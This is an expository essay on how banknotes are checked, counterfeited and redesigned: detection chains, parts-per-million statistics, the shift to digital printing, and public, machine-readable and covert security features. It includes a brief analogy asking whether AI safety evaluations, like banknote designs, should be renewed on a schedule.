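# Banknote redesign against counterfeiters, and what it suggests for renewing AI safety evaluations

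## How banknotes are checked, forged and replaced

People accept banknotes, which are made of paper or polymer, as payment because they expect others to accept them too. A note buys far more than it costs to print, so it is worth copying. The issuer, a country's central bank or treasury, tries to make copying hard by building in security features, which are difficult to reproduce but which a person or machine can check. Examples include a watermark or an ink that changes colour when the note tilts. Notes that share a design and a set of features form a series. When counterfeiters learn to imitate one series, the issuer brings out a better one.

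### From the press to the sorting machine

In the United States, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, a branch of the Treasury, prints the notes, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, issues them. According to the U.S. Currency Education Program's *Journey to Circulation*, the Federal Reserve Board pays for printing and transport, and regional cash offices supply commercial banks. In the euro area, the national central banks share this work with the European Central Bank (ECB). Nobody needs to check for fakes at this stage, because every note has come straight from the press.

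That changes once a customer takes the note out of a cash machine and spends it. Counterfeiters often pass their fakes in shops and restaurants, according to the ECB's *The Euro Banknotes* (2005), so a cashier usually gets the first chance to catch one. The ECB's *Anti-counterfeiting* page tells cashiers to feel the note, look at it, tilt it, and politely ask for another if they have doubts. Refusing a fake costs the shop nothing. If the cashier accepts it, it may go out again as change, and the customer who receives it has the next chance to catch it. In *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, the Federal Reserve Board economist Ruth Judson (2025) mentions retailers that can spot counterfeits but take them anyway, because they would rather lose the value of one note than have a confrontation in the store.

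The shop then pays its takings into a bank. An EU regulation requires banks to check euro notes before putting them back into circulation, as the ECB's *Decision of the European Central Bank* (2013) restates. A European Parliament summary of the regulation adds that banks must hand suspected fakes to the national authorities at once. In the United States, according to Judson, a bank may miss a fake and either pay it out again or ship it to the Federal Reserve. If it spots the fake, it may report it to the police and the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. It could also break the law by giving the fake back to the depositor or keeping quiet about it, though Judson considers this highly unlikely.

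Banks return the notes they don't need to the central bank. Euro area banks returned 24.5 billion in 2025, according to the ECB's annual report for that year. Central banks run these notes through sorting machines that check for wear and authenticity, the fastest at up to 40 notes a second, according to the ECB's *Examples of R&D activities carried out in the past*. The Swiss National Bank then returns good notes to circulation and destroys worn ones, while staff examine by hand the notes the machine rejects and give the fakes to the police, according to its *Sorting and destruction* page.

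These machines are very good, but they find only a small share of the fakes. Judson assumes that the Federal Reserve misses nothing in the shipments it receives. Even so, for each fake it finds, people and banks elsewhere in the United States find about 30. Most fakes are crude, and somebody notices them before they reach the Federal Reserve. The share a central bank finds also depends on how often notes come back for sorting. Chant (2004), in *Counterfeiting*, a working paper for the Bank of Canada, reports that the Bank made 21.5 percent of all Canadian detections in 2001 but only 10.4 percent of detections of $100 notes, which came back about once in ten years.

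Chant points out that the loss from a counterfeit falls on whoever is holding the note when it is detected, who may not be the person who took it from the counterfeiter. A shopkeeper who finds one in the till loses its face value, and so does a depositor when the bank finds it. Issuers do not reimburse the loss. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, will not exchange a counterfeit, and the U.S. Secret Service returns only the notes it finds to be genuine, according to its *Reporting Suspected Counterfeit Currency to USSS* (2025). Knowingly passing on a fake is a crime. People therefore have a good reason to check a note before they take it, and less reason to look closely afterwards.

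### Counting fakes

A seized counterfeit is one that police confiscate before it enters circulation. A passed counterfeit is one that somebody accepted and that was later found in circulation. Only passed counterfeits cost the public money, and each of them, as Judson observes, has fooled at least one person or machine. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, put the seized share of counterfeit US money at about 90 percent in 1970–85 and about 20 percent in 2000–07, and attribute the drop mainly to digital printing.

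The usual yardstick is parts per million (ppm): the number of passed counterfeits found in a year for every million genuine notes in circulation. In 2025 authorities withdrew some 444,000 fake euro notes, more than half of them €50 notes by the breakdown in the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). At the end of that year 31.3 billion genuine notes, or 31,300 million, were in circulation. So:

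444,000 ÷ 31,300 ≈ 14 ppm

This agrees with the figure that the ECB published, one of the lowest since the euro's launch.

It does not mean that 14 in every million euro notes are fake. The 444,000 is a year's worth of discoveries, whereas the 31.3 billion is a stock at one moment. If fakes enter circulation at a steady rate, the number going around at any time is roughly

fakes in circulation = fakes found per year × average life of a fake in years

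Judson thinks an American fake lasts about a month. If that held for the euro too, about 37,000 fakes would be in circulation at once, a little over 1 per million. But Chant followed one run of high-quality Canadian $100 fakes after police arrested the makers, and those lasted about a year on average. If euro fakes lasted that long, the number in circulation would go back up to 14 per million. The same ppm figure is therefore compatible with numbers of fakes in circulation that differ by a factor of twelve.

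The count of genuine notes can also distort the rate. Earlier studies cited by Judson estimated that between half and two thirds of US currency was abroad, while almost all the passed fakes in Secret Service records were found in the United States. A rate based on worldwide circulation would therefore be half the domestic rate or less. Some central banks also publish a different measure, the number of fakes per million notes sorted. Chant warns that this can rise simply because the bank sorts notes less often. None of these figures include fakes that nobody notices. Ppm is still reasonably useful for following a single currency from year to year, provided that people keep checking about as carefully as before.

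### Upgrades, new series and withdrawal

An issuer can respond to counterfeiting without starting again. CashEssentials, a website about cash, defines an upgrade as a change that keeps the overall design and adds one or more security features, or that prints the existing design on a new material. A new series replaces the design itself, normally with new features in it. Both are common: for 2015–2024 CashEssentials counted 43 upgrades and 59 new series in which security was the main motive. (Plenty of other new notes have had little to do with counterfeiters. Newly independent states want their own money, and governments that reform a currency after high inflation need new notes.)

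Issuing an upgrade or a new series doesn't remove old notes, those from earlier series that people can still spend. The issuer decides separately whether to withdraw them. It can destroy them as they come back for sorting, or set a date after which nobody has to accept them. The first method is slow for a denomination that comes back once in ten years. While people can still spend the old notes, a counterfeiter can ignore the new features and keep copying the old design.

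Chant calculated that a security device costing two cents a note would add about C$6 million a year to the Bank of Canada's expenses if the Bank put it only into notes that replaced worn-out ones. Introducing the device faster would cost substantially more, because the Bank would be scrapping notes with years of use left in them.

### Before the colour copier

Early issuers relied on materials and skills that the public could not easily get. They used watermarked paper and intaglio printing, in which a press forces the paper into the inked grooves of an engraved plate, leaving raised lines that a finger can feel. In the early 19th century they added the guilloche, a pattern of fine interlaced lines. These defences lasted a long time. The white British £5 note, for example, needed only minor upgrades between 1809 and 1956, according to CashEssentials. Photography made notes easier to forge,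 and in the second half of the 19th century issuers responded with colours that were harder to imitate, such as the green of the American "greenback", and with coloured fibres in the paper. Another long period of little change followed. Sweden's 100-krona note stayed almost the same from 1896 to 1964, and US notes did not change significantly between 1929 and the 1990s.

Counterfeiting in this period was largely a craft practised by organised groups. The variety of notes helped them at first. Around the time of the American Civil War, some 1,600 state banks printed their own notes in about 7,000 varieties, too many for any shopkeeper to know. Chant argues that the move to a single national currency justified more spending on security and left the public with only one set of notes to learn. Some forgers were better engravers than the people they copied. Chant mentions the Johnson gang of the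 1880s, whose imitations of private banknotes were "too perfect" because they lacked the flaws of the originals. For most of the 20th century, a counterfeiter needed engraved plates and an offset press, which were expensive and difficult to hide. Counterfeiters printed notes in large runs and then stored them. Police could seize the equipment and the stock in one raid, so most of the counterfeit money they found had never entered circulation. Colour copiers, which came onto the market in the late 1970s, began to change that.

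### A race that one side plans

In 2005 the ECB described a race between banknote designers and counterfeiters. A new security feature works well at first, but then counterfeiters' equipment improves, someone imitates the feature, and the issuer has to find a replacement. The ECB expected this cycle to speed up as other issuers adopted features similar to the euro's.

Counterfeiters can adapt quickly. Chant relays a story from Tom Ferguson, then director of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, about a simple detector that left yellow marks on genuine dollar notes. Counterfeiters soon began putting yellow marks on their fakes to make them look as if they had already passed the test. Quercioli and Smith also describe a contest among honest users of money. Someone who misses a fake may unknowingly try to spend it, and the next person may catch it, so the more carefully others check, the more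 each person gains from checking too.

Issuers manage the race against counterfeiters by planning redesigns years ahead and measuring the results. In the United States, a committee from the Treasury, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service has been developing the current series since 2011. The Bureau's *Currency Redesign* page gives planned dates of 2026 for a new $10 note, 2028 for the $50, 2030 for the $20, 2032 for the $5 and 2034 for the $100. New features take more than a decade of research, followed by years of testing. More than 10 million machines around the world handle dollar notes, and their makers need samples in advance so that the machines will accept the new design. The public typically sees it only six to eight months before issue, because an earlier look would help counterfeiters. The euro's present redesign is similarly slow. The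 ECB launched it in December 2021, expected to settle the designs around the end of 2026, and plans to issue the notes some years after that.

Counting counterfeits depends on everyone sending them to the same place. All suspected counterfeits found in the United States must go to the Secret Service, and the ECB's Counterfeit Analysis Centre collects technical and statistical information on fake euros. An issuer can therefore see which denominations counterfeiters favour and whether the numbers fall after a new series comes out. It can also adjust its plans for a redesign. While preparing its second series, the ECB said the timing would depend on which new features were available and on the counterfeiting situation.

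Developers of artificial intelligence, and outside bodies that check their work, use safety evaluations to test whether an AI model behaves dangerously or could do so. Evaluators may ask a model for help with something harmful and record whether it refuses, or give it a task on a computer and watch whether it breaks the rules to finish. Like banknote designs, these tests can become less effective over time, for instance when their questions end up in the training data of later models. Banknote issuers expect this to happen to their designs and start work on the next one while the current one is still effective. If safety tests lose their effectiveness as banknote designs do, should evaluators replace them on a schedule?

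## How copiers and printers made counterfeiting cheap

Until the 1980s most counterfeiters used offset lithography, in which a press transfers ink from a plate to a rubber roller and then to the paper. Matching a banknote's colours and fine lines this way took skill. A colour copier did most of the matching automatically.

At first few people had access to a colour copier. In 1985 only two companies sold them, for more than $40,000 each, according to *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering. By 1992 about 30,000 were in use in the United States, and a year later one model cost $13,500. The Council was more worried about home computers. A reasonably good scanner already cost only a few hundred dollars, and a basic colour printer $1,000 or less. A professional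 image-processing system cost about $1 million in 1981, but by 2007 a home computer with much better software cost under $2,000, according to the Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007).

Copiers and printers reproduce the look of a note's surface but not the raised ink of intaglio printing or a watermark inside the paper, so a careful cashier can still tell the difference. But a counterfeiter only needs a copy good enough to pass once, as the National Research Council pointed out in 1993. The Secret Service had seen people accept very poor copies in broad daylight.

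### Who makes the fakes

In its 1985 report on counterfeiting, the National Research Council worried about "crime-of-opportunity" counterfeiters, people who were not otherwise criminals but might print money if they had the chance, expected to get away with it, badly needed cash and saw the crime as harmless. It imagined, for example, an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars and stays after work to try the colour copier. In 1993 the Council supported this idea with a survey which found that 40 percent of Americans over the age of ten had taped music at home in the past year. It admitted that the analogy was far from perfect, since most home tapers were not selling the tapes.

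Before October 1992 the Secret Service had come across only a few notes made on inkjet machines. In the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases in different parts of the country. They involved 2,283 notes with a face value of just over $66,000, an average of about 11 notes and $320 per case. More than half of the cases involved $20 notes. In 23 of those the counterfeiter had passed only one note, and in 18 only two, though one case involved 432.

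In 2007 the National Research Council described the typical "opportunist" counterfeiter as a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who worked alone and printed a few notes only when needed. Opportunists spent the notes themselves or got friends to do it. They most often copied the $20 note, because nobody was surprised to be handed one. Their fakes ranged from notes printed on only one side to notes retouched for hours.

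Small-scale counterfeiting can earn more per note than large-scale production. Large producers usually sell their fakes in bulk, sometimes for as little as 10 percent of face value, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes*. An opportunist who spends the notes directly may keep the full amount. Ten fake $20 notes can therefore earn an opportunist as much as a hundred earn a wholesaler at that price. The opportunist also has almost no costs to recover, having bought the computer and printer for something else.

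### The switch to digital printing

Quercioli and Smith traced this change in Secret Service records covering 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed notes from 1995 to 2004. Digital methods produced 13.9 percent of passed fake $20 notes in 1995, 64.2 percent in 1997 and 98.5 percent in 2004. The digital share of fake $100 notes rose from 12.1 percent in 1995 to 53.1 percent in 1998, but then levelled off and was 55.2 percent in 2004. People look harder at a $100 note, so a counterfeiter has more reason to pay for good printing.

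These percentages leave out notes from Colombia, then a major centre of professional counterfeiting. The digital share is much lower if the Colombian notes are included and the fakes are measured by value. It was about 56 percent of the counterfeit money passed in the United States in fiscal year 2005, according to Secret Service figures in the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). Amateurs made most of the small fake notes by then, but professionals still produced a large part of the counterfeit money by value.

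The seized share of counterfeit US money was falling at the same time, from about 90 percent to about 20 percent. Around 1998, halfway through the decline, the trade site ATM Marketplace reported $40.3 million seized and $31.7 million passed in the United States, a seized share of 56 percent. For $5, $10 and $20 notes, the steepest fall came between 1995 and 1998, the same years in which digital printing took over, when the number of notes seized for each one passed dropped by 80 percent.

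Small producers are harder to catch because they leave less evidence. A large offset run requires buying special supplies from a few sellers, involving other people and storing the notes until a buyer turns up, and any of these can give the Secret Service a lead. Investigators also sort fakes by the marks the production process leaves, so they can link notes from a large run to one source even when they turn up in many shops. Someone who prints ten notes at home on an ordinary printer and spends them that weekend leaves very few such clues. Even if the police find the counterfeiter, the notes are already in circulation, so there is hardly anything left to seize.

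The fall in the seized share doesn't mean that fakes flooded the shops. Quercioli and Smith report that since 1970 the ratio of seized to passed counterfeits had fallen by 90 percent, while passed counterfeits had risen by 75 percent relative to the money in circulation. Multiplying what remained of the first by the growth in the second gives the change in seizures relative to circulation:

0.10 × 1.75 ≈ 0.18

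Seizures had therefore fallen by more than 80 percent. Most of the change happened because the police no longer had big stockpiles to find. The public was worse off, but by much less than the drop from 90 to 20 percent suggests.

Digital printing was probably not the only cause. The 2005 figures in *Is That Real?* suggest that foreign presses mattered as well. Leaving aside supernotes, the very high-quality fake $100 notes that the US government attributes to North Korea, they were as follows, in millions of dollars:

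| How the fakes were made | Passed in the US | Seized in the US | Seized abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printers | 29.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Copiers and laser printers | 2.2 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |
| Offset presses in the US | 2.3 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Offset presses abroad | 21.2 | 1.3 | 12.0 |

In the United States, authorities seized about 18 percent of the digital fakes and about 40 percent of those from American offset presses, which fits the explanation that small producers are harder to catch. But they seized only 6 percent of the fakes from foreign offset presses. Raids on foreign presses usually happen abroad, so they don't count in the American seizure figures. The low share seized in the 2000s is therefore probably due partly to where professionals were printing, not only to the spread of home printers.

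### Warnings and new notes

The Council's 1985 report called on the US government to start changing its banknotes at once. The Council expected good colour copiers, and scanners paired with printers, to become much more common within five years, and feared an "intractable enforcement problem" if the notes stayed as they were. It recommended a security thread, a watermark and a printed dot pattern, with countermeasures in place by the end of the decade. A second report, in 1987, repeated the call for an immediate start. As the National Research Council recalled in 1993, the second report also advised combining features that work on different physical principles, because a single new technology was unlikely to defeat them all.

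The government first made a modest change, adding a thread and microprinting to the 1990 series, which it began issuing in 1991. The U.S. Secret Service's *Design Features for Series 1990-1995 Issued Currency* attributes the change to advances in colour copiers. The thread is a clear polyester strip with lettering, embedded in the paper. A copier records light reflected from the surface, so it misses the thread, which a person can see by holding the note up to a lamp. Microprinting consists of letters so small that the copiers of the time blurred them.

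In 1993 the National Research Council expected microprinting to offer only temporary protection, since copiers and printers would soon match the fine detail of intaglio printing. The security thread was still missing from about half of all $50 and $100 notes two years after its introduction, because older notes remained in circulation. The Council recommended a fuller redesign, including colour-shifting ink and a watermark. It also suggested adding some unannounced features that the government could reveal when a new threat appeared.

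The 1996 series went much further. Judson and Porter's *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide* lists a larger portrait, a watermark, colour-shifting ink and more microprinting, as well as a thread. The watermark arrived eleven years after the Council first recommended it. Canada had acted against copiers sooner, issuing a $50 note in December 1989 with a foil patch that changed from gold to green when tilted.

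### How good were the forecasts?

The Council's most alarming number came from a simple extrapolation. Copiers and printers had produced about $1 million in fake US notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. Suppose that the amount went on doubling every year until 2000:

$6–8 million × 2⁸ ≈ $1.5–2 billion

The National Research Council put the result at $1.6–2 billion for 2000, as an illustration of how large the problem could become. It expected somebody to act long before then. In fiscal year 2005, digital fakes passed and seized worldwide totaled about $39 million, roughly a fortieth of the Council's lower figure for 2000. Digital counterfeiting had grown to about five or six times its 1992 level, doubling roughly every five years.

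The Council was much more accurate about who would counterfeit and how. In 1993 it named casual counterfeiters as the greatest threat to US currency and predicted that inkjet printers would become their main tool. Digital methods featured in fewer than 20 percent of the counterfeiting operations that authorities shut down in 1995, and in 93 percent in 2001. By 2005 inkjet fakes far outnumbered those from copiers and laser printers.

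The new notes may have helped keep the amount so far below the extrapolation, and the Council itself gave the Secret Service much of the credit for the low level of US counterfeiting. It also mattered that only the printing had become cheap. An amateur still has to hand each note to somebody in person, and a bad one seldom gets further than the first shop. Judson and Porter found that over 95 percent of the fake notes of $20 or less passed in the United States were rudimentary copies that a person with minimal training should be able to spot. The better ones totaled less than $220,000 in 2002.

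In 2007 the National Research Council also predicted that within five to ten years, casual counterfeiters would be able to match the work of a computer graphics specialist. It expected the printed image to stop protecting banknotes altogether, and advised issuers to rely more on advanced materials and on features that a scanner cannot capture. The council noted that counterfeiters were using the internet to exchange techniques and find materials, so an amateur no longer had to work everything out alone.

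The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) reports that cheap, high-quality printing technology had improved the quality of fakes, but that counterfeiting rates had fallen over the previous couple of years because police had closed several large operations. Counterfeiting can therefore fall even as printing equipment improves, at least while a few large producers make many of the fakes.

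### Copiers that refuse banknotes

A new banknote design still depends on somebody checking the note. Issuers have also tried to prevent copying by getting manufacturers to build a check into copiers, scanners and software. The check looks for a pattern printed on the banknote and stops the machine or software from processing any image in which it finds that pattern.

The earliest versions stored a small number of banknote designs in a copier, which refused to reproduce anything that matched. The National Research Council reported in 1993 that many machines had no such system, and that somebody with a knowledge of electronics could probably get around it. The Council suggested that countries put one agreed, distinctive feature on all their notes, so that a machine would not have to store every design. It also wanted the Treasury to look into hiding a serial number in every page that a colour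 copier or printer produced. Investigators could then trace a fake to the machine that made it, and amateurs would lose much of their anonymity.

Issuers and manufacturers must cooperate if machines around the world are to recognise many currencies. Central banks organise this through the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, and the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing takes part in its work. According to the National Research Council, by 2006 commercial colour printers recognised features of several major currencies and would not print the notes, under an international agreement. Some scanners and image-processing programs did the same.

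The method appeals to issuers because it works even if no cashier looks at the note. But it protects a note only if the counterfeiter's equipment is built to detect the pattern. Canada's 1986 series carried one hidden feature that stopped commercial photocopiers from copying a note and another that stopped most home printers and scanners. *The Canadian Journey*, a 2007 Bank of Canada article by Moxley, Meubus and Brown, acknowledges that machines able to read these features took some time to become common. Until then the features did little, and counterfeiters still copied the series' $20 note heavily during Canada's surge in counterfeiting in the early 2000s.

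Cost was another obstacle. The Council observed in 1993 that many inkjet printers lacked the electronics to recognise a banknote, and that adding them would make a cheap product considerably more expensive. A badly designed check could also stop a machine from doing legitimate work. The Council thought in 2006 that even a good check would deter casual counterfeiters but not a determined hacker. Such checks have no effect on offset presses. It is hard to know how much counterfeiting they prevent, because when a copier blocks a copy, there is no fake to count.

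### Cheap fakes in 2025

In 2025 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, recorded almost 68,000 fake euro notes, 6.1 percent fewer than the year before. They caused about €4 million in losses, an average of some €59 per note, according to osna.fm's *German Central Bank Reports 6% Dip in Counterfeit Euro Currency*. Losses fell faster than the number of fakes because fewer forged €100 and €200 notes turned up. Counterfeiters concentrated on simpler copies of mid-value notes, now favouring the €50 as well as the €10 and €20.

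Many of these fakes were easy to spot because they imitated none of the security features, and some were marked "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy". Notes like these were originally meant for film sets, while similar ones, often with Chinese characters on both sides, were for training bank cashiers. Currency News, a trade publication, reported in January 2025 that they are often plain paper without threads or holograms. It added that a copy the same size as a genuine note still counts as a counterfeit, and that possessing or passing one is a crime.

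People can buy prop notes ready-made, so someone who wants to pass one doesn't need a printer. The better home equipment that the Council foresaw in 2007 exists, but many of the fake notes found in German tills are made without it. Cheap copying hasn't replaced the older method of offset printing either, and some counterfeiters in Canada have recently gone back to it.

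## Security features for the public, for machines and for laboratories

Home printers and offset presses copy the picture on a banknote, so issuers rely on features that a picture lacks, such as relief, movement, magnetism and a glow under ultraviolet light. They choose different features for the different people and machines that handle the note. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Order 101-17* (2024), its policy on redesigning the dollar, names three kinds. A person can check public features unaided by touching, looking at or tilting the note. Machine-readable features need a sensor in a till, vending machine, cash machine or sorting machine. Covert features are secret, and only the issuer or a forensic laboratory checks them.

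Some central banks divide the layers further. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010), a study for the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), lists seven groups of users and suggests about three features for each, or 21 in all. Central banks count features differently, though. The ECB counts the fluorescent fibres in euro paper as six features (three colours on two sides), while DNB counts them as one.

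### What a person can check

Besides the raised ink of intaglio printing, many notes have a watermark, made by varying the thickness of the paper. The papermaker leaves slightly less fibre in some places as the sheet forms, and these thinner parts let more light through when someone holds the note up. A copier misses a watermark for the same reason it misses a security thread. Papermakers in Bologna were making watermarks by 1282.

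Colour-shifting ink contains tiny flakes made of very thin layers. Some light reflects off the top of a flake and some off a layer underneath, and the two reflections reinforce some colours and cancel others. Tilting the note changes the light's path through the flake, so a different colour is strongest. A copier records the note from only one angle, so it prints a single colour. The gold-to-green foil patch on Canada's 1989 $50 note used the same effect, though counterfeiters eventually imitated it.

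Some newer notes have a thread or stripe in which an image seems to move. The thread or stripe is a sheet of microscopic lenses over even smaller printed symbols. Each lens magnifies one spot of the printing beneath it, and tilting the note changes which spot. The eye combines the spots into one large image that slides or turns. In an early version that de Heij describes, the lenses were 30 micrometres across, less than half the width of a typical human hair, and the printing had details of about 5 micrometres. Most of the security came from that fine printing, which ordinary equipment could not match.

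The printer of a polymer note can leave part of the plastic clear. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Next Generation Banknote Project* (2014) explains how to check these windows in the country's first polymer series. The window should be part of the note, with an embossed shape and a white image that doesn't easily rub off. A paper copy has no such window unless the counterfeiter cuts a hole and fills it.

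### What a sensor can detect

Banknote paper stays dull under an ultraviolet lamp and only the fibres and inks the issuer chose light up, whereas ordinary office paper glows because manufacturers add brighteners to it. Infrared features use inks that may look alike to the eye but absorb infrared light differently, so part of the design disappears under an infrared viewer. Magnetic pigments in the ink or thread produce a signal as the note passes a sensor.

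Machines can also check paper and printing in ways that people can't. The sorting machines that DNB introduced in 1981 used reflected light to detect a pattern of raised lines and transmitted light to read a barcode hidden in the watermark. Both features later appeared in euro banknotes, but central banks stopped actively using them after a few years. The euro's version of the barcode was easier to see, and counterfeiters often imitated it.

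Ultraviolet features had a similar history. Central banks began using them in their own machines in the 1970s, and by about 1985 Dutch shops were checking them with lamps. By 2006 about 80 percent of fake euro notes imitated the fluorescent printing in some form, often more brightly than the real thing, and a cashier could easily take this for a sign of quality. In a DNB test that year, cashiers who used a lamp without training did worse than those who had no lamp, and DNB began advising shops not to rely on one.

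De Heij prefers devices that show only a green or red light, because the cashier doesn't have to interpret anything and can tell the customer that the machine won't take the note. The ECB let manufacturers decide which properties of the euro their devices would measure, and by 2010 more than 40 devices had passed its tests. The ECB says that machines which pass can reliably identify counterfeits, but de Heij points out that a new type of fake can appear at any time, so being on the list of tested devices doesn't guarantee accuracy. Manufacturers therefore need new fakes to test against. The Reserve Bank of Australia keeps counterfeits of every denomination and quality level for this purpose, according to its *Accessing Test Material*.

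### Catching a fake after it has been spent

A security feature that the public can check protects the person being paid, who can refuse a suspect note. A device at the till does the same for a shop. But most machine checks happen later, at a bank or central bank, when somebody has already lost money. Finding a fake at that stage still helps, because it takes the note out of circulation and gives the issuer evidence of what people and machines missed earlier.

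The central bank's sorting machines are especially useful because they check every note that returns to the bank, even if the people who used it never looked at it closely. The Federal Reserve's machines are decades old, and it planned to replace them between 2025 and 2028, according to its *2025 Currency Budget* (2025). Judson used data from these machines and Secret Service records to estimate how many counterfeits were circulating in the United States. The most likely figure was about one for every 80,000 genuine notes.

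Laboratories study the fakes that machines and the public find. The ECB keeps nearly 1,000 of the best counterfeits in a cabinet in Frankfurt that takes two people to open, because each knows only part of the combination (Taipei Times, 2021). The ECB sends its findings to the police and to the teams developing new security features.

Covert features let a laboratory identify a fake even if the counterfeiter has matched everything that the public and commercial machines check. Issuers don't say which ones they use. One possibility De Heij mentions is taggants, which are chemical markers in the paper or ink that give a distinctive signal in a suitable reader. Few security products used them in 2010.

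### When several checks fail together

Suppose that a cashier misses 30 percent of fakes, a commercial bank's machine misses 20 percent, and the central bank's sorting machine misses 1 percent. If the three checks fail independently of one another, the chance that a fake survives all of them is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0006

Out of 10,000 fakes, the cashier would miss 3,000, the bank's machine would miss 600 of those, and the sorting machine would miss 6 of the 600.

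Now suppose that both machines rely on the same magnetic ink, so that any fake good enough for the sorting machine also gets past the bank's machine. The sorting machine still misses 100 of the 10,000 on its own, and the bank's machine still misses 2,000. But all of the 100 are now among the 2,000, so 100 fakes get past both machines. The cashier misses 30 percent of them:

0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003

That leaves 30 fakes instead of 6. Testing each machine separately would show no change, because neither has become worse.

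| Checks that fail on the same fakes | Survivors out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Cashier and bank's machine | 20 |
| Bank's machine and sorting machine | 30 |
| All three | 100 |

An extra check reduces the number of undetected fakes only to the extent that it catches fakes the other checks miss. If the cashier, the bank's machine and the sorting machine all miss the same fakes, the first two help only by catching other fakes earlier, which still matters to whoever would have been paid with them next.

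DNB once made a much more optimistic calculation for the Dutch guilder. It assumed that a counterfeiter had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing any one feature well. With three independent features, the chance of reproducing all of them was 1 in a billion, which DNB considered safe. If a single technique could reproduce all three, the chance would be 1 in 1,000, a million times higher. De Heij states that the features must be statistically independent, but that condition is hard to meet, because a counterfeiter who buys a better press or finds a better material may improve several features at once.

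Something like this happened in Australia in 2010, when a batch of high-quality polymer $50 fakes entered circulation. They had good copies of the clear window, the embossing and the white Southern Cross printed in the window, so checking all three features would have been little safer than checking one. Police arrested the counterfeiters that year and seized three large commercial printing machines. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that it could no longer rely on polymer and the existing features alone.

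Like the National Research Council in 1987, de Heij advises issuers to combine features that depend on different physical properties, and lists six such properties: resolution, colour, optical density, geometry, mass and material. A watermark, for instance, is often the only feature that depends on small differences in mass. De Heij also recommends making features overlap. A counterfeiter can make a watermark and a foil patch one at a time if they are separate, but has to line them up exactly if they share a design. Most public features on the first euro notes did not overlap.

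### What to publish and what to keep secret

Until about 1980, central banks kept their security features secret because they thought publicity would help counterfeiters. The Swiss National Bank broke with this in 1976 by publishing a leaflet about its features, and DNB followed in 1983. Central banks had come to accept that counterfeiters would examine the notes anyway, so secrecy mainly kept the information from honest people, who had much less reason to study a banknote.

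The public needs a fairly exact description of the security features it is meant to check. The Reserve Bank of Australia considers it useful for people to know that the window in a genuine note has a pattern, but much better for them to know which pattern. Without good information, people may check the wrong thing. In late 2010, for example, a false rumour spread in Australia that a note was counterfeit if it lacked the name of the person in the portrait.

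The Bank of Canada tested its explanations of the new $20 note's security features before publishing them. For the Bank's *Security Features and Messages Testing* (2026), the polling firm Léger showed 56 people samples of the features for the note, which is due in 2027. All of them saw the three-dimensional effect of a small sphere in the stripe, even without tilting it. But they couldn't agree on the colours of a flag in a transparent window, and advised the Bank not to name specific colours, since these depend on the lighting and on a person's colour vision. Some cash handlers wanted "feel" added to the draft slogan, "Look. Tilt. Flip." The Bank now tells people to feel, look, tilt and flip in its *Vertical $20 note security features*.

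Publishing a banknote's security features tells counterfeiters what people will check, and the issuer has to pay to teach everyone else. The Federal Reserve budgeted $7.1 million for currency education in 2025. A feature also becomes hard to drop once people have learned it and shops have trained staff to check it. Issuers can limit the help to counterfeiters by withholding details until a note is unveiled. According to the Western Standard, the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, announced that the new $20 would combine three-dimensional and moving elements, but the details stayed secret until the unveiling.

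A covert feature is useful only while counterfeiters don't know what to imitate. This secrecy means that shopkeepers can't use the feature and outsiders can't judge how good it is. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since patent applications are public and may reveal how a feature works. Central banks don't even disclose exactly how often counterfeiters imitate each public feature because, De Heij explains, they don't want to act as the counterfeiters' quality control.

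Machine-readable features require a compromise on secrecy, because equipment makers need to know enough to detect them. In its *Review of the NGB Upgrade Program* (2021), an assessment of its new polymer series, the Reserve Bank of Australia regretted limiting the supply of test notes at first and thought it should have worked with the wider cash-handling industry from the beginning.

An issuer can also keep some public features unannounced until it needs them, as the National Research Council suggested in 1993. De Heij calls these dormant features and proposes advertising three features and keeping two in reserve. A counterfeiter who copies the whole note carefully may still reproduce an unannounced feature.

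### Grading features

DNB has changed its mind several times about what makes a note hard to copy. Its first notes, in 1814, had a border of musical type that only one Dutch printer owned. In 1921 it introduced portraits of historical figures, on the theory that people are good at recognising faces and would notice a wrong expression, but in 1981 it issued a note without a portrait. Around 1985 it began to favour features that only a banknote printer or paper mill could make, rather than features bought from suppliers. Holograms were a risky feature to buy in because manufacturers of postcards and gift wrapping used the same technology.

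In 1991 DNB adopted a method, based on the six physical properties that de Heij lists, for comparing a feature with the technical limits of copiers, printers and presses on the market. A feature that needs finer detail than a new printer can produce should still be hard to copy. DNB could therefore predict some weaknesses without making a fake, and then confirm them in a laboratory.

Since 2006 DNB has also scored how well real counterfeits imitate the six public features. Its staff took the ten types of counterfeit that shops and the public accepted most often and gave each feature 0 points for no imitation, 1 for a poor one and 2 for a good one. By 2010 no counterfeit had scored more than 10 out of 12, and the average was about 6.5 and falling. These scores are more informative than a count of how often counterfeiters attempt a feature. Fake €20 notes, for example, always had a foil stripe,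 but many used ordinary commercial foil that looked nothing like the original.

Grading a feature before anyone has attacked it is harder. In 2007 the ECB presented a system that graded features' resilience from 1 (most resistant) to 6 (least resistant). Experts scored each feature on eight criteria, including the equipment, materials and skills needed to copy it, how well it survived wear, and the results of simulated attacks, but they used only three of the six grades. The National Research Council's scoring method had the same problem, giving nearly every feature a similar score. SecureCalc, the US method that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing presented in 2009, also turned experts' judgements into numbers.

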